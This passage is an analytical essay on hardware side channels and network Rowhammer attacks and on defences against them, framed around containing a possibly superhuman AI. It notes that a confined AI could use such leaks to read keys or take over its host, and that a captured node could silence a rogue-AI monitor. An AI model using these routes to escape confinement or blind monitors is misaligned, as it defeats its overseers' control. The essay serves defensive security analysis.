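On Linux the attack could read any part of memory on modern Intel processors, at 8 bytes per second, with all the existing protections switched on. VUSec's program followed the operating system's list of running programs to the one that held the administrator's scrambled password, and copied only that. The news site Linuxiac stresses in *New Spectre-v2 BTR Attack Can Leak Linux Kernel Memory* that nobody can use this remotely to steal a password, since the attacker must already be running code on the computer. Linux now clears the processor's stale predictions when it reuses such memory.

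Semiconductor Engineering describes another local attack, VMScape, which researchers at ETH Zurich published in September 2025. It lets a customer's virtual machine read the memory of the program that manages it on the host computer, including disk encryption keys.

| Attack | Where the attacker is | Fastest reported rate |
|---|---|---|
| NetSpectre (2018) | Across a local network | 60 bits an hour |
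| Hertzbleed on SIKE (2022) | Across a local network | About 10 bits an hour |
| GATEBLEED with Spectre (2025) | One network hop away | 240 bits an hour |
| VMScape (2025) | In a virtual machine on the target | 920,000 bits an hour |
| Branch Target Reuse (2026) | In an ordinary program on the target | 230,000 bits an hour |

A local attack doesn't always require a break-in. Anyone who opens a web page lets the page's author run code in the browser. VUSec found that Branch Target Reuse could work in Firefox and estimated that it would read tens of bytes per second, but demonstrated only the main step of the attack. Cloud companies also run strangers' programs. Some could confine these programs with Oracle's GraalVM, which uses instructions to keep each memory access within bounds, but VUSec was able to jump past those instructions. The attack failed there only because GraalVM's routine housekeeping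 happened to erase the processor's predictions first, and VUSec thinks an attacker could get around this.

An AI confined to its owner's computer is already where these attacks have to start, and it could use them to read other programs' passwords or keys there.

### Known attacks and discoveries by AI

None of these attacks appears to have a publicly confirmed victim. The Hacker News reports that researchers got past the protections of Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs many customers' code side by side. They accessed no customer data, and Cloudflare said it had fixed the problem and found no sign that anyone had used such an attack in the previous three years.

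This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. A thief who copies a key by timing replies leaves behind only a record of many ordinary requests. A million requests for one bit would normally set off an alarm, but *NetSpectre* points out that the attacker can avoid this by sending them slowly and accepting a lower leak rate. I think the better explanation is that criminals have easier methods. Somebody who can get in with a stolen password has no reason to spend days measuring nanoseconds. A superhuman hacker might have reason to do so if the system had no such easy openings.

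AI systems have begun to find timing leaks in software. In September 2025 OpenSSL's developers announced CVE-2025-9231, a flaw in the library's code for SM2, a Chinese standard for digital signatures. On 64-bit ARM processors, the time needed to make a signature depended on secret data, which might have let a remote attacker recover the private key. Stanislav Fort of the security company AISLE reported the flaw, and AISLE says its AI system found it. Fort measured the timing difference but didn't try to recover a key over a network. Most websites weren't at risk, because OpenSSL doesn't support SM2 certificates for secure web connections unless somebody adds the feature.

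The SM2 flaw is the same kind that Brumley and Boneh exploited in 2003. Finding a new class of processor leak, as the discoverers of Spectre did, would be a much greater achievement, and apparently nobody has yet credited an AI system with finding one. But parts of that work don't require great intelligence. In *Osiris* (2021), Daniel Weber and colleagues used a program to generate combinations of processor instructions and test whether one instruction changed the running time of another. It found four new timing side channels in Intel and AMD processors. A search like this needs little more than the right type of processor and plenty of time.

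## Causing memory errors over a network

NetSpectre and Hertzbleed copy secrets from a server without altering anything on it. Network traffic can also change the contents of a server's memory, even if the server's software has no flaws. An attacker who does this is trying to influence the machine, so the defender can't work out the possible damage from the number of bits that cross the link.

### How Rowhammer works

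The main memory of most computers, called DRAM, stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell. The charge leaks away, so the computer refreshes every cell, typically every 64 milliseconds, by reading it and writing it back. The cells are arranged in long rows, and to read a single byte the chip has to *activate* the whole row, copying it into a buffer and then writing it back.

Each activation makes the cells in nearby rows leak slightly faster. Normally the next refresh comes long before this causes an error. But if something activates one row tens of thousands of times between two refreshes, a weak cell nearby can lose so much charge that the chip misreads it, and the refresh then writes the wrong value back. This effect is called *Rowhammer*. Yoongu Kim and colleagues described it in 2014. Their chips needed at least 139,000 activations within 64 milliseconds, and later experiments caused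 errors with 43,000. A row takes about 50 nanoseconds to open and close, so a fast attacker has time for more than a million activations in those 64 milliseconds. But after the first read, the processor keeps a copy of the data in its cache and doesn't go back to the DRAM, so the attacker has to find a way around the cache.

Every program relies on memory keeping whatever was last written to it. Rowhammer makes this part of the hardware model false, so the host of Yudkowsky and Soares's quiz can answer yes to the question about forbidden memory.

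In 2015 Mark Seaborn and Thomas Dullien used the effect to take over a computer from an ordinary program. An operating system keeps *page tables*, which determine what memory each program may use. Their program hammered rows that it was allowed to read until a bit flipped in a page table and gave the program access to the table itself. It could then give itself access to the rest of memory. A programmer who reviewed the operating system would find no mistake to correct, and switching to a different operating system would not fix the weak cells.

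Only some cells are weak enough to flip, and their locations vary between memory modules, even those of the same model. An attacker who buys an identical computer can practise on it but won't learn which bits will flip in the target. But a cell that has flipped once will usually flip again, so an attacker who finds one in the target can use it later.

### Throwhammer

Until 2018, every published Rowhammer attack required the attacker's code to run on the target, even if only as a script in a web page. Tatar, Krishnan and colleagues removed this requirement in *Throwhammer* (2018) by using *remote direct memory access* (RDMA), a feature of fast network cards in many data centres. With RDMA, a server sets aside part of its memory as a buffer, and clients request data at particular locations in it from the server's network card. The card fetches the data without involving the server's processor,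 so each request causes a memory access at a location the client chose.

The researchers repeatedly requested data from pairs of rows with a third row between them. Reading each of two rows 300,000 times in 64 milliseconds takes 9.4 million requests per second, which a 10-gigabit-per-second link can carry. Over such a link, they sent 11 million packets per second and flipped one bit after 700 seconds. At 40 gigabits per second, they sent 52 million packets per second and, in half an hour, flipped 464 different bits on one pair of memory modules and 185 on another. Both pairs were DDR3, an already old type of memory, and a standard test program had shown they were vulnerable.

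The server's hardware allowed the network card to use only the buffer, and the attacker never asked for anything outside it. But the memory rows next to the buffer held other data, and bits flipped there too.

To show that an attacker can use such flips, Tatar and colleagues attacked a version of memcached, a program that many websites use to keep frequently requested data in memory. The attacker stores many items on the server, hammers the buffer, and reads the items back to see which have changed. Each item also contains the address of another item. Flipping a bit in one of these addresses can make the server treat the attacker's own data as a genuine item, which lets the attacker read or change any of the program's memory. About 1.2 percent of the flips were in a suitable place. Finding one took five minutes on the first pair of modules and 19 minutes on the second.

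That calculation assumes that the attacker can delete an item and have the server reuse its place in memory. The version of memcached that the researchers attacked didn't support this, so an attacker would have to fill the memory with small items and hope that one landed in the right spot. In that case, only 0.2 percent of flips from 0 to 1 would give the attacker control, while 0.5 percent would crash the program. An attacker who kept trying would have about a five in seven chance of crashing it before succeeding.

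Tatar and colleagues also built a defence, ALIS, which surrounds the network buffers with unused guard rows so that any flips there do no harm. Consecutive addresses are often not in consecutive rows, so ALIS has to work out where each piece of memory physically is. In long tests, no bits flipped outside the protected buffers. One of the two protected programs ran 0.4 percent slower, and the other slowed negligibly. But ALIS guarantees only one guard row on each side, and Kim's group had already seen flips eight or more rows away. A cautious owner would leave a wider gap and test it on her own memory.

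### Nethammer

Most home and office computers don't have RDMA. *Nethammer* (Lipp, Gruss and colleagues, 2018) instead used the memory accesses that any computer makes when it handles a packet. The operating system runs much the same code and touches much the same addresses for each packet. One function ran six times per packet on some versions of Linux.

They calculated that a 500-megabit-per-second link can deliver about a million minimum-size packets per second. At six memory accesses per packet, that is 393,000 accesses in 64 milliseconds. Accounting for the preamble and short gap that Ethernet requires before each packet lowers the estimate to about 286,000, still twice the number needed to cause errors in Kim's chips.

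These accesses hammer the DRAM only if they bypass the cache. This might happen because the server's network software uses memory that the processor never caches, or contains an instruction that flushes data from the cache. The main case in *Nethammer* involves Intel's Cache Allocation Technology (CAT), which lets a cloud company limit each customer's share of the cache so that one busy customer doesn't slow down the others. If the share is very small, processing each packet pushes out data that the next packet needs, and the processor has to fetch that data from DRAM again.

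| Attack and target | Traffic | Bits flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Throwhammer, DDR3 with RDMA | 40 gigabits per second | 464 in 30 minutes |
| Throwhammer, same memory | 10 gigabits per second | One after 700 seconds |
| Nethammer, desktop whose software flushes the cache | Up to 500 megabits per second | One every 350 milliseconds |
| Nethammer, server with CAT | 500 megabits per second or more | 45 an hour |
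| Nethammer, another server with CAT | 500 megabits per second or more | 10 or 11 in 4 hours on two of its memory settings |
| Nethammer, phone | Under 16 megabits per second | None in 12 hours |

The fastest result is also the least realistic. Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues installed network software that flushes the cache, and they say in the published version of *Nethammer* (2020) that the only such driver they found in public code was outdated. On the servers with CAT, they limited the code that handles packets to the smallest share of the cache the processor can assign. The attack was much faster when the second server was busy with other work, producing 27 bit flips in 15 minutes at 35 percent load.

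Unlike in Throwhammer, the attacker can't choose which rows to hammer and so can't control which bits flip. Most of the reported effects are damage. One machine would no longer start, apparently because a flipped bit had made a program overwrite the operating system with its data. Others froze, or stopped responding to the keyboard or the network, and one rejected all logins until somebody restarted it.

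The attacker can improve the odds by filling the memory with useful targets. Services that store software projects recognise their users by public keys, and some let anyone request all the keys, which loads them into memory. If a bit flips in an RSA public key, the attacker has a reasonable chance of computing a private key that matches the altered version, and can then log in as that user until the server reloads the original. Lipp and colleagues calculate that if 4,096-bit keys fill 80 percent of memory, almost 80 percent of flips will hit one. But filling that much of a server with eight gigabytes of memory, like their test machines, takes 12.5 million keys, and a service with a million keys would fill only about 6 percent.

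Another target is a server that tells browsers which website certificates are no longer valid. One common program marks a revoked certificate with the letter R and a valid one with V, and the codes for these letters differ in a single bit. Each entry takes up about 800 bits, so even if entries filled the memory, only about one flip in 800 would make a revoked certificate appear valid. At 45 flips an hour, this would take about 18 hours on average, and the machine would have to keep running despite all the other flips.

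### An engineer's objections

In 2022, a hardware and software systems engineer argued in an online discussion of AI risk that attacks like Rowhammer are far less practical than the research papers suggest. According to the engineer, the attacker's intelligence matters less than whether the target makes the attack easier, for instance by running strangers' code. The engineer compared Nethammer to an especially harsh radiation environment, because both flip bits at random, and pointed out that satellites keep working in such conditions.

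One of the engineer's conditions, that the target has to run the attacker's code, was already out of date. *Understanding Rowhammer Attacks through the Lens of a Unified Reference Framework* (2019), a survey, treats network Rowhammer as the only truly remote kind because the attacker runs nothing on the target. The engineer mentioned Nethammer as an exception, but not Throwhammer. The comparison with radiation doesn't fit Throwhammer, because its attacker chooses the addresses and can check which bits have changed.

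The attacker also may not need to start with exact knowledge of the hardware, the software and the contents of memory. The memcached attack depended on detailed knowledge of how that program arranges its data, but the program is widely available. The attacker found the weak memory cells by experimenting on the target over the network, without knowing any physical addresses. A superhuman hacker would probably find it easy to learn how the software works. The experiments on the target are harder to avoid, and they give the defender a chance to notice the attack.

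An attack over a network doesn't have to be continuous, but pausing can make it very slow. Lipp and colleagues argue that hammering has to be intense only between two refreshes, so an attacker could send traffic for a few hundred milliseconds and then pause to avoid attention. That works well against the machine that flipped a bit every 350 milliseconds. The server with 45 flips an hour needs about 80 seconds of hammering for each one. Hammering it for 0.3 seconds every minute would produce a flip about every four and a half hours, and most flips are useless. A patient attacker might accept this, but the owner could replace keys or restart programs in the meantime.

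The engineer's warning that the target will probably crash agrees with both sets of experiments. Crashing is a serious obstacle for a thief who wants to stay unnoticed, but not for a saboteur. An attacker with thousands of similar servers to choose from can also crash most of them and still have others to try.

*Error-correcting memory* (ECC) is a stronger defence against these network attacks. It stores extra bits with each word of data, which usually let it correct one wrong bit and detect two. Three wrong bits in the same word may get past it. Lipp and colleagues assumed the target had no ECC, and some hosting companies do rent out such machines. In 2018 they wrote that ECC would probably make the CAT-based version of their attack "very improbable to succeed". In 2020 they no longer considered ECC a real limitation, because Lucian Cojocar and colleagues had bypassed it. But Cojocar's group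 ran its code on the target and carefully searched for cells that would flip together. Nethammer can't aim at such cells, so the 2018 statement fits the evidence better. *Towards Remote Attestation of Microarchitectural Attacks* (2026) adds that searching for these cells triggers errors that the computer can detect and record.

Finally, the engineer recommended having three separate computers do the same work and compare results, so that two can outvote one that goes wrong. Neither network experiment tested this, but there is good reason to expect it to work, because the weak cells are in different places in each machine and the attacker needs the same wrong result from two of them. If one flip in 500 gives control of a machine, as in the less favourable memcached attack, a single round of flips has about a one in 80,000 chance of giving control of at least two of the three. But the computers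 have to compare their stored data often and repair any differences. Otherwise the attacker can corrupt one machine and then spend as long as necessary on the next. Voting also doesn't protect against a software flaw that all three share.

The engineer counted no real-world Rowhammer attacks in the eight years after the technique was discovered. *GPUThor* (Root, 2026), an article for the security company Kaspersky, still called an attack of this kind on a server "largely theoretical" in September 2026. As with timing attacks, the lack of known victims is only weak evidence about an attacker who has run out of easier methods.

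### Defences in the memory chips

Memory manufacturers responded to Rowhammer with *target row refresh* (TRR), which looks for rows with unusually many activations and refreshes their neighbours early. Lipp and colleagues moved the same DDR4 memory from a computer without working TRR to one that apparently had it. Flips in the directly adjacent rows disappeared, but flips farther away were about as common as before. They concluded that TRR doesn't stop Rowhammer. It evidently prevented some flips, but the remaining ones are enough for an attacker who doesn't care which row changes. Other researchers later defeated TRR by accessing many rows in patterns that made it refresh the wrong ones.

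The latest DDR5 standard includes a more thorough method. *PVAC* (2026) explains that each row has a counter for its own activations, so the memory can refresh the neighbouring rows before the count reaches the dangerous level. If the counters work and the manufacturer has set the level correctly, no pattern of accesses should cause Rowhammer, however cleverly the attacker chose it. A defender can rely on this method much more than on a device that tries to recognise known attacks.

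But the method protects only against the effect it counts. *JENGA* (2026) lists two other ways to disturb DRAM, RowPress and ColumnDisturb. In RowPress, the attacker holds a row open for longer, so the same number of activations does more damage. Manufacturers can allow for this by lowering the permitted count, but only once they know about the effect. The number of activations needed to cause errors also keeps falling as manufacturers make cells smaller and put them closer together. By 2020, researchers had found chips in which about 10,000 were enough.

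Defences can also create channels. With *refresh management*, a related feature, the computer gives a memory chip extra time for protective refreshes after a certain number of activations. These refreshes cause delays, and *Not so Refreshing* uses the feature for side-channel attacks on graphics card memory. *JENGA* shows that an attacker can use counter-based defences to disrupt systems that must respond by a fixed deadline, such as a car's brake controller. Such a system can fail even if every bit in its memory stays correct.

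### Rowhammer on graphics cards

Since 2025, researchers have extended Rowhammer to GPU memory. All the GPU attacks described here need code running on the card, so they aren't network attacks. The first, GPUHammer, produced only eight bit flips across four sections of memory on one Nvidia card. Nvidia recommended error-correcting codes (ECC), which stopped the attack.

Hu, Brown and colleagues went much further in *GDDRHammer* (2026). They flipped bits in the GPU's own page tables, which let them read and change all of the host computer's memory. According to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, this works only if the IOMMU, a hardware unit that restricts which memory a device may use, is off, as it is by default on many computers. In April, another group took over a computer with the IOMMU on. Tom's Hardware reports that most of 25 tested cards with GDDR6 memory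 were vulnerable, but researchers couldn't compromise newer cards with GDDR6X or GDDR7.

In August 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto published GPUThor, an attack on four Nvidia workstation cards that also defeats ECC. According to The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026), earlier GPU attacks accessed the hammered row about as often as the decoy rows meant to divert TRR. GPUThor gets past TRR by accessing the hammered row far more often, which works because TRR on these cards seems to act only about once in 72 refresh intervals. TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* reports that GPUThor's effective intensity is 6.6 times that of earlier attacks.

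With ECC off, the worst-affected card had about 378,000 flips per gigabyte, compared with 758 for GDDRHammer and 16 for GPUHammer. With so many flips, several are more likely to fall close together. The four cards had a total of 387 cases of two flips in the same 16 bytes and two cases of three.

With ECC on, a day of hammering one section of an RTX A6000's memory caused 11 errors that the card detected but couldn't correct, and one that it missed. One undetected error is too few to give a reliable rate. Each detected error stops everything running on the card until someone resets it, so an owner who watches the error counters would have plenty of warning. Even so, the researchers gained full control of the host computer. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* says they did this on all four cards with ECC on, whereas The Hacker News mentions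 only the A6000.

GPUThor's code is an ordinary GPU program with no special permissions, so another customer on a shared card could run it, as could a confined AI allowed to write and run its own GPU programs. The researchers advise owners to restrict untrusted programs and avoid sharing cards between customers. None of the four cards uses HBM, the stacked memory in the largest data-centre GPUs, so these results don't show whether the attack would work there.

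### What a rate limit has to count

The engineer also argued that a network switch could defeat Nethammer by dropping unexpected packets or limiting how many get through. The phone experiment is consistent with this, since a slow link produced no flips. A defender can estimate the limit needed. If each packet activates the same row six times and the memory fails after 43,000 activations in the 64 milliseconds between refreshes, the attacker has to send at least 112,000 packets per second, or 26,000 if the memory fails after 10,000 activations. A limit of 1,000 packets per second allows only 64 packets between refreshes, or 384 activations, about 1/26 of what is needed to cause errors in even the weaker memory.

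The limit also has to apply over short periods. If a switch lets through 100,000 packets a minute but doesn't spread them out, nearly all of them could arrive within 64 milliseconds on a one-gigabit-per-second link and cause more than half a million activations.

Whether a packet limit is safe also depends on what the server does with each packet. If each request makes the server activate the same row of DRAM 200 times before the next refresh, then 64 requests cause 12,800 activations, and the limit of 1,000 packets per second is no longer safe for the weaker memory. A clever attacker would look for requests like this, much as the attackers in Hertzbleed found messages that magnified the effect of a single bit. The server's designers can measure the worst case in advance if it runs a small, fixed program, but not if it runs a large program that changes every week.

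Network Rowhammer doesn't refute premise 3 of the reply from physics, because engineers can still slow down or disconnect the link, but it does show that they can measure the wrong thing. The owner of Tatar's server could have known her network's exact capacity in bits per second, but the safety of her data depended on how often a row was activated between refreshes. The restriction on her network card was also only a rule about addresses, with no physical barrier between the buffer and the next row, less than a thousandth of a millimetre away. Guard rows, by contrast, put distance between the buffer and other data.

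Both network attacks needed a fast link to inadequately protected memory and a server that responded to nearly everything it received. They are therefore poor evidence that an attacker could corrupt the memory of a machine that accepts a few short messages per second, discards any that don't fit a fixed format, and runs the same small program on each of the rest. Such a machine might still do something harmful in response to a valid message, but the attacker couldn't cause that by hammering its memory at this rate.

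## Designing the permitted channels so that little can pass

A shielded room doesn't protect a server from attacks that arrive over its own network link. Defenders of the reply from physics can answer that builders should also restrict the permitted channels until an attacker can't send enough to trigger physical effects inside the machine and can't tell from its replies whether any have occurred. Builders would then no longer need a complete list of those effects, which nobody has ever had.

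### A machine that accepts very little

The engineer who doubted in 2022 that Rowhammer was practical also described how to build such a machine, starting with what an attacker can control. The machine runs one small program from memory that software can't change, and its processor won't run anything stored elsewhere. A separate device in front of it drops unexpected packets and limits the rate of the rest. Valid messages have a fixed layout and a maximum size, and each includes a code that only someone with a secret key can produce.

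| Restriction | Attack it stops | What it bounds | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only code | Installing or altering a program | The instructions the machine contains | Somebody has to visit the machine to fix a bug |
| Fixed message format | Oversized or malformed messages | The number of different messages | Nobody can send anything the designers didn't foresee |
| Authenticated senders | Orders from strangers | Who can give orders | The owner has to distribute and guard keys |
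| Rate limit | Network Rowhammer, and attacks that need millions of replies | Messages per second | Genuine users wait at busy times |
| Three machines that vote | Faults in one machine | How many machines must fail in the same way | Three times the hardware, plus constant comparison |

The engineer was right that a machine with read-only code can't run new code from an attacker, but an attacker can sometimes misuse the code already there. The AVC Advantage, an American voting machine, stops if its processor tries to run instructions from outside read-only memory. In 2009 Stephen Checkoway and colleagues showed that they could still make it steal votes. A flaw in how the machine read memory cartridges let them overwrite its record of where to continue after each subroutine, so it ran fragments of its own program in an order they had chosen.

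A fixed format helps because a program that always reads the same small number of bytes never has to deal with an oversized input. It can also make it possible to test every possible message. Suppose each message contains a 32-bit network address and one of 16 reasons for raising an alarm. There are 2³⁶ such messages, about 69 billion, and testing a million per second would take about 19 hours. The engineer suggested sorting the messages into groups that the program should treat alike and testing a few from each. That is faster, but it can miss a flaw that affects only one message in a group.

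Some systems have to read whatever strangers send. Another participant in the discussion asked about one example, a monitor that searches internet traffic for signs of a rogue AI. The engineer proposed running the search on a row of exposed computers and assuming that attackers might take them over. Each exposed computer can report to a central supervisor only by filling in the fields of a fixed alert, which a simple separate chip sends. The chip also sends a signal a hundred times a second to confirm that it is running.

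An attacker who controls one of these computers can raise false alarms, or keep the signal going and report nothing. The engineer admitted that a silent computer has the same effect as detection software that misses the rogue AI. The fixed alert protects the supervisor from being hacked, but not from receiving false information.

The engineer was too confident that nobody could steal the authentication keys through a side channel. The machine ignores everyone who doesn't already have the key, but it has to use the key to find out that a message is forged. If it compares a 16-byte code one byte at a time and stops at the first mistake, a forger who can time the rejection can find the bytes one after another, in at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses instead of up to 2¹²⁸. A constant-time comparison prevents this, and it also helps if the machine never answers a forged message. Since an attacker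 can record a genuine message and send it again, each message also needs a number that the machine accepts only once.

A low rate limit makes remote timing attacks very slow. At ten messages per second, the million replies that NetSpectre used for each bit would take 28 hours, so if the owner changed the key every month, an attacker would learn about 26 bits of each key. Hertzbleed's 44 million requests would take 51 days, and the attack would probably fail anyway, because it needed hundreds of requests to arrive at once.

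### One-way links

A one-way link, or *data diode*, is usually a glass fibre with a light source at one end and a light sensor at the other. No signal can travel back, because the receiving end has no light source. Builders have to check that this is true of the actual parts, since ordinary network equipment puts a source and a sensor in the same unit.

Many nuclear plants use outward-only links to send readings from their control systems to office computers. An attacker in the office network can't send the control system anything, which rules out network Rowhammer and Hertzbleed's crafted messages. But a hostile program inside the control system could send out secrets at the link's full speed.

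Governments use inward links to bring files from public networks into secret ones. These links send no replies to an outside attacker, so NetSpectre and Hertzbleed, which depend on timing replies, fail. Throwhammer would also be much harder, because its attacker had to read data back to see which bits had flipped. Harmful files can still get in.

A diode therefore reduces the capacity in one direction to zero and leaves the other direction unchanged. The main drawback is that the sender never learns whether a message arrived. Common internet protocols rely on acknowledgements, so they don't work over a diode without special software at both ends. Senders usually repeat the data instead. If each copy has a one percent chance of getting lost, independently of the others, all three copies of a message will be lost one time in a million. A diode doesn't suit a bank or an online shop, because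 they need answers from their customers, and a second diode in the opposite direction would recreate a two-way link.

### Replies on a fixed schedule

A server that has to answer can hold each reply until a fixed time after the request. In the Hertzbleed attack on Cloudflare's library, each batch of requests took a little over 660 milliseconds. If the server had sent every batch of answers after exactly 700 milliseconds, the attacker would have learned nothing from the timing. This method hides timing differences whatever their cause, provided that every reply is ready by the fixed time. The server needs a separate clock for this, because a delay measured in the processor's own cycles would stretch whenever the processor slowed down.

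Everyone then waits as long as the slowest request could take. If a typical reply takes 2 milliseconds and the slowest takes 50, a server that handles one request at a time drops from about 500 replies per second to 20.

Finding out how long the slowest request takes is also hard. Braun, Jana and Boneh (2015), in *Robust and Efficient Elimination of Cache and Timing Side Channels*, measured it on the machine they wanted to protect. Their system delays only the functions a programmer has marked as handling secrets. It runs each function many times under heavy load to set a limit, then makes every later run last that long. It also gives the function its own processor core while it runs, so other programs can't watch it through the core's caches. Protecting a web server's encrypted connections this way made connecting less than 5 percent slower. Earlier systems that delayed a whole service had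 slowed it by 90 to 400 percent.

The delay has to be very precise. A program that waits by repeatedly checking the clock can stop only when it checks, so its finishing time still reveals a little about when the real work ended. Braun and colleagues add a random wait beforehand to hide this. They also ignore up to one in 100,000 of their measurements when setting the limit, so about one run in 100,000 may finish late. An attacker who found slower inputs than the testers had tried could make late finishes much more common.

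Late replies matter because the moment at which a system sends a packet can in principle encode an unlimited amount of information (Zhang, Askarov and Myers, *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems*). The same researchers had already found a way to limit the leak without knowing the worst case in advance, described in *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (2010). They wrap the server in a component that releases its replies at predicted times. If a reply isn't ready when its turn comes, the component switches to a slower schedule. Between these switches the replies are perfectly regular, so an attacker learns only when each switch happened.

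Suppose a busy server starts with one reply every millisecond, doubles the interval whenever a reply is late, and never needs more than a second per request. After ten doublings the interval is 1,024 milliseconds, and no reply will be late again. A year has about 3.2 × 10¹⁰ milliseconds, so 35 bits can specify when one doubling happened, and 350 bits can specify when all ten did. The timing of the replies therefore can't reveal more than about 350 bits in a year. This limit grows only with the logarithm of the time, so it is already 264 bits after the first day. If nobody knows how long a request can take, the number of doublings can also keep growing, and the limit grows with the square of the logarithm.

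This is far less than the 10,000 bits per second that freely timed replies could carry, but 350 bits is still more than a 256-bit key. The owner can lower the limit by starting with a slower schedule. If the first interval is 512 milliseconds, only one doubling can happen and the timing reveals at most 26 bits in a year, but the server sends two replies per second instead of up to a thousand. Askarov and colleagues describe this tradeoff in general terms, saying that their method can meet any limit on leakage if the owner accepts lower performance. These limits hold only if the server never goes back to a faster schedule, since each return would give the attacker new doublings to observe.

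### Fixed frequency and separate hardware

Fixing the processor's frequency stops Hertzbleed but not GATEBLEED. Holding a chip at 3 gigahertz when it could run at 4.3 cuts the work it does by about 30 percent. Fixing the frequency also puts no limit on other kinds of leaks. For example, the processor still draws more power for some data than for others, which somebody can measure at the power cord. If a server already answers on a fixed schedule, fixing the frequency adds little protection against remote attackers. It is more useful against hostile programs on the same machine, since they can time the processor without waiting for a reply.

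Separate hardware gives better protection against such programs, because they can't read a secret from a chip that never holds it. It stops VMScape, Branch Target Reuse and GPUThor from reaching one customer from another, and it limits an attacker who breaks in to the secrets on one machine. But if ten customers each need a tenth of a server, giving each a whole server leaves 90 percent of the hardware idle.

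Many companies therefore separate only their most valuable keys. They keep a signing key in a small dedicated computer called a hardware security module, which returns signatures but never reveals the key. A hacker who takes over the main server can't copy the key but can still ask the module to sign things, so the module also needs a limit on how many signatures it produces and for whom.

### Time protection in seL4

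Where separate hardware costs too much, an operating system can try to make one processor behave like several. The most thorough attempt uses seL4, a small operating system kernel (the core program that controls the hardware) whose developers have mathematically proved many of its properties. The seL4 Foundation has announced a completed proof that seL4 keeps programs isolated from one another on 64-bit ARM processors, under certain assumptions. The confidentiality proof depends on an assumption about side channels, listed in the Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume*. The proof shows that one program can't read another's memory, but doesn't cover what a program can learn by timing its own work.

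Programs that take turns on a processor share its caches. If the first program fills part of a cache with its own data, the second finds its data gone and runs slightly slower, so the first can send it a message. Spectre attacks get their secrets out in this way. In 2019 Qian Ge and colleagues proposed *time protection*, which combines three measures:

1. The kernel gives each program its own part of the large caches, by choosing memory addresses that the hardware stores in different places.
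2. The small caches and the processor's records of past jumps can't be divided like this, so the kernel erases them at every change of program.
3. Erasing takes longer when there is more to erase, so the kernel waits until a fixed time before it starts the next program.

Their tests on x86 and ARM processors showed that these lacked necessary features, such as a way to erase everything the first program had left behind. Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023), in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, used CVA6, an open-source RISC-V processor, running on a reprogrammable chip. Researchers had added an instruction that erases all the hidden state in the processor's core and then waits until a set time. The instruction made the core only 0.4 percent larger. Wistoff, Heiser and Benini (2024), in *fence.t.s*, closed the timing channels of a faster and more complicated RISC-V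 core, reducing its performance by 1 percent.

Buckley and colleagues also measured how much one program could leak to another through the kernel, before and after giving each program its own copy. The sender made a particular kernel request to send a 1 and did nothing to send a 0, while the receiver timed the same request. With a shared copy, each attempt carried 0.0096 bits, so leaking a 256-bit key would have taken about 27,000 attempts. With separate copies, the result fell to 0.0001 bits, which random variation in the samples would produce even without a leak. The experiment can't rule out a real leak of that size, which would carry the key in 2.6 million attempts.

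A proof could rule it out. Nobody outside the manufacturer knows the order in which a modern processor accesses memory, so Buckley and colleagues list every address that the kernel might touch while serving a program, and their proof covers every possible order. They proved that if all these addresses belong to the current program's share and the kernel erases and waits correctly, then no other program's secrets remain in any part of the processor that the current program can observe. A computer has checked this proof, but in 2023 Buckley and colleagues had not yet proved that seL4 itself meets the conditions.

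*Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) reports that this work was still going on in July 2026. In September, *Where are we with Time Protection?* (Sison, 2026) explained that the original plan had hit a problem. Many older proofs rely on the fact that reading memory changes nothing, but the new method adds to its list of addresses at every read. This broke more than 685 proofs, on top of those the group had already repaired.

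The attempt has been useful even though the proof isn't finished. Ge's group had tried to close one leak by loading some shared data into the cache at every change of program, so that the cache would always be in the same state. While working on the proof, Buckley and colleagues found that this doesn't work reliably, because the result depends on the rule a particular cache uses to discard data. They now think the kernel can stop sharing nearly all of that data.

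The 2023 proof covers one processor core and programs that never communicate, and it leaves out heat, power, radio and sound. Even one-way messages between programs are hard to secure. When program A sends a notification to program B, the kernel has to write to B's memory, and the time this takes depends on what B has been doing. This leaks information about B to A, although information was supposed to flow only from A to B. Making every notification take the same time isn't enough, because A can also detect traces that the write leaves in the small caches. A one-way optical fibre avoids this problem because the receiving end has no light source to send a signal back.

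### What a proof about a machine covers

*Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) predicted success "for hardware that honours this contract". The contract is a hardware model that sets out guarantees about how the processor behaves. Trustworthy Systems, the research group that created seL4, states that its proof assumes the hardware works correctly and that nobody has tampered with it.

The proof in the quiz's question about forbidden memory has far fewer gaps. It covers every program on the machine, as well as the processor and memory down to the factory layout of their transistors, which the host stipulates is accurate. The only remaining assumption is that transistors behave in their usual simple way, and Rowhammer violates it.

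An obvious response is to add the missing effect to the model and prove the theorem again. Nemati's thesis, *Secure System Virtualization* (2017), describes an attack that used the cache to get past the isolation between programs, even when researchers had verified the software on a model without caches. Nemati then added data caches to the model and showed how to repair the proof. *Granite* (2026) presents a method for proving that a processor's design leaks nothing through timing except what a written contract allows. Programmers can then write software that is safe under that contract. But a manufacturer can still build a chip that differs from its design, and the contract covers only timing.

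In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue that the only way to guarantee safety is to build powerful AI that provably meets specified requirements. Their approach relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. An untrusted AI can write a program and a proof that the program is safe, and a small, well-tested checker can accept or reject the proof. However intelligent the AI is, it can't produce a valid proof of a false theorem. Tegmark and Omohundro also propose hardware that will run only programs with such proofs.

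Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), objects that mathematical proofs are about symbols. He thinks that for the physical world researchers will at best get guarantees about rough approximations, valid for short periods. The objection is serious for a proof that an AI's actions won't harm the people of a city, because nobody can write down an accurate model of a city. It is much weaker against a proof about a box that runs one program and accepts 69 billion possible messages, though that proof still depends on its hardware model.

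Researchers show no sign of running out of physical effects to add to their models. They have had to revise the models separately for caches, wrong guesses, power-saving units and changing clock frequencies, and after Rowhammer they found RowPress and ColumnDisturb. A designer can do better by limiting a quantity that many effects depend on. For example, a rate limit and a small program can keep each memory row's activations to about a twenty-fifth of what even weak chips withstand. If she also proves that the program never holds a row open for longer than a normal read, this safety margin covers RowPress too.

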